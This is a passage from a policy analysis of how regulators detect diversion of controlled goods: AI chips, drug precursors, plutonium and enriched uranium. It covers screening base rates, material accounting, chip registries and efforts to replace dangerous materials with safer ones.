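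When illicit orders are rare, catching more of them makes flags only slightly more reliable. In the second row, a perfect hit rate would raise the share of genuine flags only from 15 to 17 percent, while cutting the false alarm rate from 5 to 1 percent would raise it to 48 percent.

If lawful orders double and illicit orders stay the same, false alarms double and a flagged order is less likely to be illicit. If illicit orders double too, a flagged order is as likely to be illicit as before, and the only change is that investigators have twice as many flagged orders to follow up.

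Officials can also run a second test on the orders that the first one flagged. Suppose one order in 10,000 is illicit and each added test is independent, with the same error rates as the first. A second test cuts the 500 false alarms to 25, and a third cuts them to about one. About 37 percent of the orders still flagged are then illicit, though the three tests together miss more than a quarter of illicit orders. The tests may not be independent in practice, because a front company with a convincing website, a real bank account and forged end-user papers may pass all three for the same reason.

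### Notices for precursor exports

Controls on drug precursors show how a well-designed test can work even when diversion is rare. Under the 1988 UN drug convention, a government can ask to be notified before certain chemicals, including acetic anhydride, are exported to its territory. Its officials then check that the named importer exists, ordered the chemical and has a plausible use for it, and they can object to the shipment. The International Narcotics Control Board's online system carries more than 30,000 of these notices a year.

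Nobody knows how many of the notices conceal a diversion. If one in 1,000 did, the screen in the table would flag 27 of the 30 diverted shipments along with about 1,500 lawful ones. Asking importers whether they placed the orders should produce far fewer false alarms than looking for odd patterns in paperwork. If the false-alarm rate were 0.1 percent, only about 30 lawful shipments would be flagged, and nearly half of all flagged shipments would be diversions.

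p is a share of orders, so it can't be determined from the low illicit share of acetic anhydride by weight alone. If traffickers buy in lots a tenth of the usual size, their share of orders is roughly ten times their share by weight.

Traffickers adapted to the notices by buying acetic anhydride inside a country, where no export notice applies, and smuggling it out. Chip smugglers have used the same gap, since a domestic sale involves no export for a licensing officer to screen. In the relabelling case of December 2025, Hao Global agreed to buy more than 7,000 H100 and H200 chips for about $160 million from Lenovo's American business. Lenovo told The Wire China that this was "a standard U.S. domestic sale" to a customer who had falsified its identity and compliance assurances.

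### Chip orders and BIS's capacity

For AI chips, the share of genuine flags could be surprisingly high. Epoch AI's median estimate of chip smuggling in 2025 is about 3.7 percent of the capacity sold that year. If the illicit share of orders was similar, about 41 percent of the flags from the example screen would be genuine. Officials could raise that share by excluding the five largest owners from the screen, assuming little diversion runs through them. Smuggled chips are equivalent to about 11 percent of the remaining stock, and at that rate 69 percent of flags would be genuine.

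Illicit orders currently make up a large enough share of the chip market that officials can find them by screening, despite the market's size. If enforcement improved so much that only one order in 1,000 was illicit, the same screen would raise more than 50 false alarms for every real case and would look useless. An agency that judged its screening by the share of flags that led to a prosecution would therefore see its score fall as the control succeeded in reducing diversion.

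Investigators still have to follow up on the flags. BIS had fewer than 600 employees and a budget of just under $200 million in 2024, according to CSIS's *Mismatch of Strategy and Budgets in AI Chip Export Controls*, and semiconductors were one of hundreds of technologies it policed. CNAS put the enforcement part of the budget at about $55 million, less than half of the $140 million that smugglers probably made in three reported cases. The White House asked Congress to raise BIS's total budget from $191 million to $313 million for the 2026 fiscal year.

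BIS completed roughly 1,500 overseas checks in the 2023 financial year, covering every kind of controlled good. In the earlier hypothetical, 13,000 chip shipments a year each hold 1,000 H100-equivalents. If 3.7 percent were illicit, the example screen would flag about 430 illicit shipments and 630 lawful ones. Visiting every flagged buyer would use about 70 percent of BIS's overseas checks. If the typical shipment held 100 H100-equivalents, there would be ten times as many flags, seven times what BIS could check. The constraint is the number of orders per investigator, which depends partly on the size of each order.

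Some smugglers work in very small lots. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, searched trade data and found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went to China or Hong Kong through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, an average of about $270,000 each, which is the price of perhaps ten chips. C4ADS counted only records that named the chips, so it found only smugglers careless enough to name them. Its total is tiny compared with any estimate of the whole trade.

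Manufacturers check some buyers as well. According to Epoch AI, one broker's $120 million order for 2,400 chips was large enough to trigger a mandatory visit by Nvidia staff to check that the equipment was properly installed. Epoch AI still counts the chips as diverted. An installation check won't catch a smuggler unless the visitors also ask who owns the building. In 2025, Nvidia's chief executive said publicly that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to a CyberScoop commentary in favor of moving enforcement "from the airport gate to the factory floor".

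### The Supermicro indictment

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three men with conspiring to divert servers to China, in the largest diversion case so far. If the allegations are true, the scheme got through several rounds of screening. The indictment does not name the manufacturer, but Fortune (2026) identifies it as Supermicro and reports that the company itself has not been accused of wrongdoing.

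The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and senior vice president of a server manufacturer, and Ruei-Tsang Chang, who managed its Taiwan office, had a Southeast Asian company order servers as if for its own use. According to prosecutors, the manufacturer shipped the servers to Taiwan and then to the buyer, identified only as Company-1. A logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes, and they went to China. False documents named Company-1 as the end user so that the manufacturer's compliance staff would approve the sales.

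Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth reached China between late April and mid-May 2025.

In August 2025 the manufacturer audited a warehouse that Company-1 had rented. By then, prosecutors say, the real servers were in China, and the defendants had put "dummy" servers, non-working replicas, in their place. They staged thousands of dummies in total. Some of those used in the audit were later in place for a Commerce Department inspection. Before that inspection, the third defendant, a broker named Ting-Wei Sun, and another broker allegedly used a hair dryer to remove labels and serial-number stickers, which they then stuck on the replicas. The warehouse's surveillance cameras filmed them.

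The size of the market probably does not explain this diversion. Supermicro's revenue was about $5.8 billion in the quarter from April to June 2025, so the servers diverted in those few weeks would amount to nearly 9 percent of a quarter's sales, a conspicuous order. Prosecutors say it got through because senior insiders vouched for the buyer and knew what the compliance staff would look for. A comment in Fortune (2026) calls the scheme "pretty sophisticated" and says that the compliance function apparently did not detect it. The screening formula assumes a fixed hit rate, but the rate may be close to zero against people who can study the screen.

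Company-1's inability to use the servers it was buying was a better clue than the paperwork. According to the indictment, as quoted by Epoch AI, the company "did not have the capacity to store or use" them. Epoch AI estimates that the orders contained about 80,000 chips. Running them would take well over 100 megawatts, and a power connection of that size is much harder to fake than a warehouse full of boxes. Inspectors can also expose a replica server by asking to switch it on. BIS put a hold on shipments to Company-1 long before the indictment became public, so someone had become suspicious.

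### Accounting for plutonium

Nuclear inspectors rely less on screening buyers than on auditing what a plant has in stock. For each period the operator draws up a material balance:

Material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − removals − closing stock

Suppose a plant that extracts plutonium from spent fuel starts the year with 500 kg, takes in 7,500 kg, ships 7,400 kg and ends with 560 kg. The balance is 40 kg short. Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014), in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?*, list possible reasons, which include powder stuck in the pipework, scrap that is hard to measure, poor estimates, incompetence and theft. Inspectors can't rule out theft until somebody finds the plutonium. They may be wrong if they raise the alarm, but waiting could make them miss the IAEA's one-month deadline for detecting the abrupt loss of one significant quantity of separated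 plutonium.

Whether a 40 kg discrepancy is alarming depends on how accurately the plant can measure. The plutonium arrives in spent fuel, which the plant dissolves in acid, so the operator has to calculate the amount from the liquid's volume and the plutonium concentration in a sample. If each batch had an independent error, the errors would largely cancel over a year. But a gauge that reads one percent high does so on every batch, and the discrepancy grows in proportion to throughput.

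A one percent measurement error at a plant that separates 7 to 8 tonnes of plutonium a year amounts to 70 to 80 kg, or nine to ten significant quantities, each about enough for one bomb. At a plant that separates 300 kg a year, the same percentage error is 3 kg, less than half of one significant quantity.

In 1990 Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology worked out what this meant for Rokkasho, a plant in northern Japan designed to reprocess 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, retells and updates the analysis. It uses an IAEA formula for the smallest loss that accounting can be expected to detect:

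E = 3.29 × σ × A

Here σ is the relative measurement error and A is the amount of plutonium that passes through between two stocktakes. The 3.29 is the sum of two margins of 1.645 standard errors each. Inspectors have to ignore any shortfall smaller than the first margin to keep false alarms to 5 percent, and a real loss has to exceed that threshold by the second margin for them to catch it 95 percent of the time.

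With a one percent error and one stocktake a year, Miller's figure for Rokkasho was 246 kg, more than 30 significant quantities. The alarm threshold is half of that, about 123 kg. If a thief took 8 kg over the year, enough for one bomb, the chance of an alarm would be about 6 percent, compared with 5 percent if nobody took anything. Inspectors could therefore learn almost nothing from the annual balance about whether a bomb's worth of material was missing.

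The same formula gives very different results at smaller plants. The figures for Karlsruhe and Tokai use capacities from Ehinger and Johnson's *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (2009), and the plutonium figure for Tokai assumes fuel similar to Rokkasho's.

| Plant | Spent fuel a year | Plutonium a year | One percent error | Detectable loss (E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karlsruhe, Germany (closed) | 30 tonnes | 0.3 tonnes | 3 kg | 10 kg |
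| Tokai, Japan | 100 tonnes | 0.9 tonnes | 9 kg | 31 kg |
| Rokkasho, Japan (design) | 800 tonnes | 7.5 tonnes | 75 kg | 246 kg |

This is the clearest support for premise 3 in the three markets. A larger lawful throughput hides a larger theft than a smaller one measured equally well. But this effect depends on the throughput of each plant. Ten plants the size of Karlsruhe would together handle 3 tonnes a year, and inspectors could close a separate material balance for each.

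Real shortfalls have been large. At a plutonium fuel plant in Tokai, 69 kg was unaccounted for by 1994, mostly powder stuck inside the equipment. The operator spent $100 million cleaning out and replacing the equipment before it could announce in 1996 that the figure was below 10 kg. At the neighbouring reprocessing plant, Japan admitted in 2003 to a cumulative discrepancy of 206 kg, then attributed all but 59 kg to waste and radioactive decay. Lyman doubts that anyone could know those figures so precisely.

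A broken pipe at Britain's Thorp plant leaked solution containing about 190 kg of plutonium, or 24 significant quantities. The accountants noticed the loss before the safety staff did, which counts somewhat in the method's favor. But although the plant's owner had told an IAEA symposium four years earlier that its near-real-time accounting was "fully operational", the leak went unnoticed for eight months.

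### Cameras, seals and more frequent balances

Defenders of safeguards acknowledge the limits of measurement. Ehinger and Johnson, who describe the system at Rokkasho, write that inspectors always knew their measurements could not statistically detect the loss of one significant quantity from a plant of that size. Their answer is to balance the material accounts more often and monitor the points where material could leave the plant.

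Shorter periods between stocktakes make much smaller losses detectable, because E depends on the throughput in each period. In an average week Rokkasho would separate about 145 kg of plutonium. E would be one percent of that, or just under 1.5 kg, which gives a detectable loss of about 5 kg. But a proper stocktake of a large plant itself takes about a week. Inspectors at Rokkasho therefore planned to verify the plutonium in process about every ten days without emptying the equipment, at times when most of the plutonium would be in tanks they could measure.

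Frequent balances are good at catching an abrupt theft but much weaker against someone who takes 150 grams a week. Each loss is far below the weekly error, and adding up the weeks brings back the shared errors that caused the original problem. Frequent balances also produce more false alarms. If each balance has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, 36 balances a year would produce about two a year at a plant where probably nobody is stealing. Screening orders has the same problem. Kuperman and colleagues warn that operators who get too many false alarms may ignore them or switch the system off.

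Throughput matters far less for cameras and seals, because a thief has to carry plutonium past the same detectors whether the plant separates 300 kg a year or 7 tonnes. Rokkasho has about 70 camera systems and more than 50 measuring and monitoring systems. Twelve cameras watch the storage ponds from above, and radiation detectors in the unloading canals show whether spent fuel is moving in or out. Inspectors helped calibrate nearly 100 tanks, can visit at short notice and share an on-site laboratory with the Japanese authorities.

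It is hard to know how well the cameras and seals work. Miller calculated the detectable loss, but nobody can do the same for the chance that 70 cameras will catch an insider. Kuperman and colleagues point out that cameras and seals can't cover many parts of a reprocessing plant, which has thousands of pipes, valves and pumps. Lyman adds that the system depends on the cooperation of the operator and the government, while the most important case is a government that doesn't cooperate. Lyman also found no report on Rokkasho's safeguards that claimed the IAEA's detection goals could be met there.

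One episode supports both sides. To make sure its measurements would be right, the operator built a full copy of the tank where it would first measure the dissolved fuel. Tests in the real plant then showed that air was collecting under metal sheaths in the tank and distorting the pressure readings, and the operator had to cut the sheaths away at great cost. Inspectors found a shared error of the kind that accounting can't average out, but it had gone unnoticed through years of careful design.

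Rokkasho has still not begun commercial operation. Jiji Press' *Japan Faces Tough Road Ahead over N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant* (2026) reported in May that the completion date had moved 27 times and stood at the end of March 2027. In August, *News Watch (August 3,2026)* (2026), from CNIC, a Japanese group critical of nuclear power, reported a 28th postponement. The operator's plan was modest even before that. International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New provisional operation plan for Rokkasho* (2026) gives 0.6 tonnes of plutonium in the first half-year of operation and 3.2 tonnes a year by the 2030 financial year. For now, the delays limit the uncertainty about the plant's plutonium more than its cameras do. At 3.2 tonnes a year, with a one percent error and annual stocktakes, the detectable loss would be 105 kg, or 13 significant quantities.

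### Enrichment plants

Lawful enrichment is even larger relative to the amount needed for a bomb, but inspectors can more easily detect one kind of misuse. A plant that makes reactor fuel should contain no uranium enriched much above 5 percent, so inspectors wipe surfaces with cloths and send the cloths to laboratories that can analyse single particles. In January 2023 they found particles enriched to 83.7 percent at Iran's Fordow plant, where Iran had declared a maximum of 60 percent.

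The laboratories are looking for material that should not be there at all, so the amount of lawful uranium around it makes little difference. This partly explains why controls on enrichment have lasted even though the dangerous fraction is so small. Swipes don't help if a state diverts ordinary reactor fuel to a secret plant and enriches it there. To detect that, inspectors have to return to the material balance, with the less strict goal of detecting the loss of 75 kg of uranium-235 within a year.

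### Counting chips and the Megaspeed gap

Chips don't have the measurement problem. They come in whole units with serial numbers and, unlike bulk materials, don't leave residue in pipes. An auditor who can reach all of them can count 100,000 exactly.

The chip trade has no boundary that inspectors can monitor. A reprocessing plant is a declared building, and inspectors know where plutonium enters and leaves. Once a chip is sold, the owner can move it to another building or resell it, often without telling anyone. The United States has tried to get other governments to monitor chips. In March 2025 it was asking Malaysia to track every shipment of Nvidia chips, so that servers would reach the intended data centre and not "suddenly move to another ship", as the Malaysian trade minister put it in Fortune (2025).

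Reported figures for Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, show what a material balance for chips might look like. According to a Bloomberg investigation quoted by Epoch AI, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia's catalogue of Megaspeed's sites listed equipment equivalent to about 86,000 chips. The difference is about 50,000 chips, or 37 percent of the imports.

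These chips are only alleged to have gone to China. One of the two figures counts customs entries and the other counts equipment on site. Chips could also have been in storage, on the way to a data centre or at a site that Nvidia did not visit. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none was diverted. Crypto News Navigator, summarising the Bloomberg report, says that most of the newest chips had arrived more than six months earlier and that Nvidia's visitors saw only a few thousand of them. If that is right, a delivery backlog looks less likely. Tom's Hardware reports that US officials had noticed a mismatch between the company's imports and its known data-centre capacity, and that Singapore's government is investigating.

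An auditor with the right access could settle the matter with a small sample. Suppose the auditor has the serial numbers of all 136,000 chips, picks ten at random and asks to see them. If 37 percent are gone, the chance that at least one of the ten is missing is 1 − 0.63¹⁰, or 99 percent. Ten would also be enough if the company owned ten million chips and 37 percent were missing. A smaller missing share requires a larger sample. To have a 95 percent chance of detecting 760 missing chips in a stock of a million, an auditor would need to check about 3,900.

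By contrast, a reprocessing plant can't solve its problem with a bigger sample if the gauge itself is wrong.

### Location checks and a chip registry

The sampling calculation assumes that the auditor has a list and can tell a real chip from a dummy. CNAS has proposed measures that would help with each.

One option is a requirement to notify BIS of every export, re-export and change of ownership of a controlled chip. This would amount to a registry, and the number of entries would be manageable. Designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips by late 2025, while the United States alone registers more than 250 million vehicles. Officials could compare what a company has bought with what it says it has, and see when a buyer has more chips than its buildings can hold. The registry would also have to cover sales inside the United States to catch a case like Hao Global's.

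A registry by itself only records what companies claim. Company-1 would presumably have registered its servers with the same false papers it allegedly gave the manufacturer, so the entries must be checked against the chips themselves.

CNAS also proposes software that lets an owner prove that a chip is not in China. One method uses the speed of light to limit how far away the chip can be. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 km away. Southern China is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least about 26 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore over fibre. A chip across the strait in Johor could answer in two or three milliseconds.

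Estimating a chip's location from its response delay is imprecise. It can distinguish Malaysia from mainland China but not Hong Kong from Shenzhen. A smuggler can't make a distant chip look closer by adding equipment, because extra equipment only adds delay. But a smuggler who extracted the chip's secret key could leave a small device in Malaysia to respond in its place, so the method depends on how well the hardware protects the key. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had built location software for its customers, but it is optional, so smugglers will not use it.

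Most smuggled chips would stop responding to location checks, but so would some lawful chips, because they break, sit in boxes or run on networks closed to the outside for security. If 5 percent of lawful chips and 90 percent of smuggled chips failed to respond, the results would match the table at the start of this section. But chips are smuggled in batches, while faults and repairs affect only a few chips at a time across many sites. If 2,400 chips from one order all stopped responding in the same week, that would be much stronger evidence of smuggling than 2,400 scattered failures, and BIS could send an inspector to one address. C4ADS also calls for "meaningful post-sale end-user verification", and location checks would at least help a small agency decide where to start.

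Serial numbers and response times would not reveal who is using a chip remotely. A chip in Johor may respond quickly enough to pass a location check while a prohibited customer in Hangzhou is using it. After the November 2026 rule, officials need to know who is renting the chip as well as where it is.

### The size of the account

Premise 3 compares a diversion with the whole lawful market. For an auditor, the better comparison is with the smallest account that can be reconciled separately. The 50,000 chips in the Megaspeed allegation are about 0.25 percent of all the AI chips shipped by late 2025, a share that seems easy to hide, but they are 37 percent of what one company reportedly bought.

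On this view, a huge market can be fairly easy to police if a few buyers account for most of it and their stock can be counted. For AI chips, officials could reconcile the records of the five largest owners, verify them with small samples, and spend most of their inspectors' time on everyone else. The five companies would also lose more from a ban on buying chips than they could gain by reselling a few thousand.

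Plutonium has few buyers, but it can't be counted exactly. There are only a handful of large reprocessing plants, and inspectors can be present at one around the clock, but the plant's plutonium balance will still be uncertain by enough material for several bombs.

Diversion is harder to detect in chemicals than in either of these. There are many buyers, and they use up what they buy. An inspector can't count the phosphorus trichloride a plant bought last year if it has since been made into herbicide and sprayed on fields. The best available check is to compare purchases with the amount of product sold, but this is imprecise because chemical yields vary. If a plant uses 10,000 tonnes a year and an auditor can predict its consumption to within 2 percent, 200 tonnes could go missing without standing out. That is about a sixth of what Syria declared, and far more than a terrorist group would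 need. Market size does hide diversion here, much as premise 3 holds, and inspectors have to depend on sellers who report suspicious orders, informants and signs of weapons work.

The advantage chips get from concentration among large buyers may not last, because smaller buyers' share of Nvidia's sales has been growing. If that continues, companies like Megaspeed will own more of the chips, and BIS will have to account for the chips of many more buyers with a staff that must also monitor every other dual-use export.

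## Replacing lawful uses of dangerous materials

A government can also shrink the lawful trade it has to watch by helping buyers switch from a dangerous material to a safer one. This requires finding a substitute, proving that it works, paying for the conversion and then stopping sales of the dangerous material. The substitute has to do the lawful job but be of little use for the harm that officials fear.

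Replacement complicates the argument being tested, which treats lawful demand as independent of the controls. If a control has reduced the number of lawful buyers over decades, the small market that remains is partly a result of the control. Someone who counts the buyers today could mistake an effect of the control for the reason it lasted.

### Research reactors

In 1978 the US Department of Energy began a programme to convert research reactors from highly enriched uranium (HEU) to low-enriched uranium, usually enriched to 19.75 percent, just under the 20 percent threshold for HEU. By the end of September 2025 it had converted 111 reactors and isotope plants or verified that they had shut, according to the department's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation FY 2027 Congressional Justification*. *The Final Stretch* (2020), from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, counts 33 countries,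 plus Taiwan, that have got rid of all their HEU.

The programme had 200 reactors on its list in 2014 and had dealt with 88 of them, according to the National Academies' *Reducing the Use of Highly Enriched Uranium in Civilian Research Reactors* (2016). Without the 111 conversions and closures, there would be at least 180 civilian users of HEU today instead of about 70. Some reactors would have closed anyway because of age, but conversions outnumber closures. An earlier count in World Nuclear News' *IAEA highlights work to convert research reactors* gives 71 reactors converted and 28 shut.

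The main technical obstacle is fuel density. A reactor core has a fixed amount of room for fuel and needs a certain amount of uranium-235. If enrichment, the share of the uranium that is uranium-235, drops from 93 percent to 19.75 percent, the core must hold 4.7 times as much uranium to contain the same amount of uranium-235, plus slightly more to offset the neutrons absorbed by the extra uranium-238.

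In 1988 the US nuclear regulator approved a low-enriched uranium-silicide fuel that holds 4.8 grams of uranium per cubic centimetre. It can replace highly enriched uranium (HEU) fuel that holds up to about 1 gram per cubic centimetre, which was enough for many reactors. High-performance reactors use denser fuel to produce intense neutron beams from small cores. A core that uses 1.6 grams of HEU per cubic centimetre would need at least 7.5 grams of low-enriched uranium in the same volume. Uranium-molybdenum alloys can hold that much, but early test plates swelled under irradiation, and engineers have been working on the problem for more than twenty years.

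The most recent conversion used such an alloy. The National Nuclear Security Administration's *111th reactor conversion advances nuclear nonproliferation and innovation in partnership with Japan* (2025) describes a ten-year project in which a Korean institute turned the alloy into powder and the French company Framatome pressed the powder into fuel for two cores at Kyoto University. But the Kyoto facility runs at almost no power, so it can't test whether the fuel would survive in a high-performance core.

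Many of the remaining reactors cannot run properly on any low-enriched fuel that regulators have approved, according to the National Nuclear Security Administration's *Qualification of New LEU Fuels for Research Reactors*. Physics Today's *Reactor conversions need time not more money* reported before 2018 that the last of six US reactors was due to convert in 2032. One of the six, at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, goes through about six cores a year, each with more than 9 kg of uranium-235, for a total of over two significant quantities annually. The National Academies recommended temporarily switching to fuel enriched to 45 percent or less while new low-enriched fuels are in development. Fuel at 45 percent needs about twice as much uranium as weapon-grade fuel, while low-enriched fuel needs nearly five times as much.

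Ending the HEU trade has been harder because the United States is not the only supplier. A 1992 law stopped most American HEU exports to reactors whose operators had not agreed to convert. Russia then took over much of the market, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2019). Russia sent 620 kg to three French reactors between 1996 and 2004 and 300 kg to Germany under a 1998 agreement. Germany's FRM-II reactor started up on HEU in 2004, 26 years after the conversion programme began.

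The programme is also slow. It went from 88 facilities to 111 in about eleven years, and at that rate the remaining 70 reactors would take more than thirty. Congress gave the office responsible $143 million for 2026, or roughly $2 million per remaining reactor, though some of that money pays for supplying uranium. A government can afford this for 70 customers but probably not for 70,000.

### Medical isotopes

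Hospitals use technetium-99m in tens of millions of scans a year. It comes from the decay of molybdenum-99, which producers make by putting small uranium plates, called targets, into a reactor. About 6% of uranium-235 fissions yield molybdenum-99. Only a few percent of the uranium-235 in a target fissions, so when a target is made of highly enriched uranium (HEU), the uranium left in the waste is still HEU.

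A target made with low-enriched uranium yields about a fifth as much of the isotope as one with the same mass of highly enriched uranium (HEU). Producers compensate by packing more uranium into each target and irradiating more targets, which gives them more uranium to dissolve and more liquid waste. In 2009 the National Academies expected conversion to raise costs by less than 10 percent for at least three of the four large producers. The price of a scan would rise by less than 1 percent, because the isotope is a small part of that price. From 2013 Medicare, the US public health insurer for older people, paid hospitals an extra $10 for each dose made without HEU.

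Congress loosened the export rules for isotope makers in 2005, but in January 2013 it passed a law to end the trade. According to the Federal Register's *Exports of U.S.-Origin Highly Enriched Uranium (HEU) for Medical Isotope Production* (2021), the law barred regulators from licensing HEU exports for isotope production after seven years. The Energy Secretary could postpone the ban for up to six years if there was too little molybdenum-99 from other sources to meet American patients' needs. Producers can't build up a reserve to cover a shortage, because molybdenum-99 loses about 22 percent of its activity every day.

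In January 2020 the Energy Secretary found that supply was still too low and postponed the ban for two years. Regulators issued the last export licence that April, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United States secures HEU-free supply of Mo-99* (2021). In December 2021 the energy and health secretaries certified that supply was sufficient, and the ban took effect on 2 January 2022. Three of the four major producers had converted by then, and the fourth has since converted too.

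The isotope trade is the clearest case of a control reducing lawful demand. The deadline gave producers a reason to convert, and the option to postpone it protected patients if conversion ran late. But the ban covers only isotope production, and the United States still supplies highly enriched uranium to some research reactors at home and abroad, as GAO reported in August 2026.

### Pseudoephedrine and phenylephrine

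Drug makers replaced pseudoephedrine much faster, but the substitute does not seem to work. When US law restricted sales of pseudoephedrine in 2006, manufacturers switched many cold remedies to oral phenylephrine. Phenylephrine is not practical for making methamphetamine, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already allowed it in over-the-counter medicines, so companies did not need new trials. By 2022 American shops were selling about 242 million packages of phenylephrine products a year, compared with 51 million of pseudoephedrine.

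Later evidence suggested that oral phenylephrine does not work. The gut and liver break down nearly all of a swallowed dose, and FDA reviewers concluded that less than 1 percent reaches the bloodstream in active form. In 2015 Meltzer and colleagues published a trial of 539 adults with hay fever, in which doses of up to four times the usual 10 mg relieved congestion no better than a placebo. The FDA's *NDAC Briefing Document* asked an advisory committee in September 2023 whether the drug was effective. The committee voted unanimously that the data did not show that the standard dose works, and it found no good evidence for a higher dose, according to the FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Proposal to Remove Oral Phenylephrine from the OTC Monograph*.

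FDA proposed in November 2024 to remove oral phenylephrine from the list of decongestants that companies may sell without individual approval, and took comments until May 2025. Companies can keep selling it until a final order takes effect, a year after FDA issues the order. The consumer group Public Citizen supports removal in its *Comments on the FDA’s Proposed Order Regarding Removal of Oral Phenylephrine*. RAPS's *FDA proposes removing oral phenylephrine from use* reports that the industry's trade association opposes removal, partly because phenylephrine is the only oral decongestant that customers can buy without purchase restrictions.

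The control on pseudoephedrine, a methamphetamine precursor, created a market for any pill that could stay on the open shelf, whether or not it relieved congestion. If phenylephrine leaves the market and a tenth of its sales move to pseudoephedrine, lawful demand for pseudoephedrine will rise by almost half. That increase matters less for methamphetamine production than it would have in 2006, because large-scale producers have moved to other precursors.

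Replacement can be quick even in a very large market, provided that one new design suits nearly everyone. Tens of millions of customers changed drugs within a few years because a small number of manufacturers changed their recipes. By contrast, about two research reactors convert each year, because many need a fuel designed specifically for them.

### New demand for higher-enriched fuel

Lawful demand can also grow back. Many companies designing new reactors want high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), which is enriched to between 5 and 20 percent, compared with 3 to 5 percent for ordinary power reactor fuel. Higher enrichment allows smaller cores and longer periods between refuellings, and some designs can't sustain a chain reaction without it.

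HALEU enriched to 19.75 percent is the same material that replaced HEU in research reactors, but planned reactors would need it in larger quantities. Lyman (2025), in *Development of a Category I Quantity for High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium*, estimates their needs at hundreds of kilograms to tens of tonnes. In 2018 the American nuclear industry's lobby group asked the government to make more than a hundred tons available each year, over a hundred times the world's yearly civilian use of HEU.

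In *The weapons potential of high-assay low-enriched uranium* (Science, 2024), Kemp, Lyman and colleagues argue that using this material, known as HALEU, in power reactors removes a safety margin. They trace the 20 percent line to the 1950s, when American officials judged that uranium enriched below 10 percent was useless for weapons in any quantity, but that enough uranium between 10 and 20 percent could be used. Research reactors held too little to matter, and later security rules exempted everything below 20 percent. Using an unclassified formula for explosive yield, they estimate that several hundred to 1,000 kg of 19.75 percent uranium could match the Hiroshima bomb. Current rules aim to prevent theft of highly enriched uranium, but only to detect theft of HALEU early. They want the weapons laboratories to conduct a new review, and suggest either limiting power-reactor fuel to 10 or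 12 percent or guarding larger amounts of richer fuel as strictly as highly enriched uranium.

Cosgrove and Read (2024), in *On the practicalities of producing a nuclear weapon using high-assay low-enriched uranium*, reply that the formula was derived for much richer material, in which the chain reaction grows far faster. The formula predicts an explosion of about 50 kilotons from 10 tonnes of 6 percent uranium, which they take as a sign that it is a poor guide to whether a weapon is practical. They add that J. Carson Mark, the former weapons designer whom Kemp and colleagues cite, told Congress that the penalties of using such material were "quite tremendous".

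The two sides also disagree about cost. Kemp and colleagues say that many designs could go ahead under a lower limit "with only modest economic consequences". Cosgrove and Read trace this claim to a workshop on very small reactors and argue that it doesn't apply elsewhere. Fast reactors, which run on high-energy neutrons, need more than 12 percent, so a lower limit would either rule them out or push their designers towards plutonium.

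The American Nuclear Society (2024) adds that research reactors have used HALEU for more than sixty years with no evidence of attempted diversion. That record is reassuring about small quantities but is weaker evidence about tonnes. Some forms of the fuel would also be awkward to steal. *Reducing Proliferation Risks with High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium Fuels in Reactors* calculates that a thief would need about 150,000 fuel pebbles, two years' supply for a reactor, to collect 1,000 kg.

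Outsiders can't settle the dispute over weapons, because the relevant test data are classified. All the parties supported an official assessment. In *NNSA Administrator Jill Hruby Issues Statement on Understanding and Assessing the Risks*, Hruby (2025) said the NNSA was finalising plans to commission a National Academies report.

A second risk, which doesn't depend on the formula, is that a state with centrifuges can enrich the fuel further, as the National Academies note. With tails at the natural level, the calculation used earlier for reactor fuel shows that making one bomb's worth of HEU takes about 130 kg of 19.75 percent uranium and 440 SWU, compared with 1,300 SWU from ordinary reactor fuel. A reactor holding 5 tonnes would contain enough feed for nearly 40 bombs. Low-enriched uranium is therefore a good substitute where the fear is theft by terrorists, but a weaker one where it is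 a government with its own enrichment plant.

Demand for HALEU is now leading to contracts. Oklo (2026), a reactor company, announced in November that it had agreed to buy HALEU from the enrichment company Centrus, with deliveries from 2029. The purchase draws on money Meta has prepaid for electricity. The fuel would supply up to five reactors for several years. World Nuclear News' *Centrus, Oklo deal secures fuel for Ohio reactor deployment* (2026) reports that the deal will help Centrus expand its capacity.

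The office that converts research reactors now also supplies HALEU for advanced reactors. It has provided more than a tonne and expects to have provided over seven tonnes by the end of the 2027 financial year. In March 2026 it shipped 1.7 tonnes from a closed Japanese research facility, according to the National Nuclear Security Administration's *DNN Sentinel* (2026). Some of the supply comes from diluting surplus HEU, which reduces the stock of weapon-usable material. But the supply also helps build an industry that will need far more HALEU than the old stocks can provide.

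### Plutonium for reactor companies

American policy on plutonium has reversed more sharply. The government had planned to dilute its surplus and bury it in New Mexico, at an estimated cost of $19 billion over three decades, according to Latitude Media's *DOE advances talks to fuel advanced nuclear reactors with old plutonium*. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of Energy to halt most of that work and offer the material to industry as fuel.

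The Department of Energy (2026) has been negotiating with five companies, including Oklo, since 27 May 2026. It is offering 19.7 tonnes of plutonium, or about 2,460 significant quantities. The companies would pay for processing and have to submit security and safeguards plans. Oklo's chief executive describes the plutonium as "bridge fuel" for reactors that would otherwise wait for enriched uranium.

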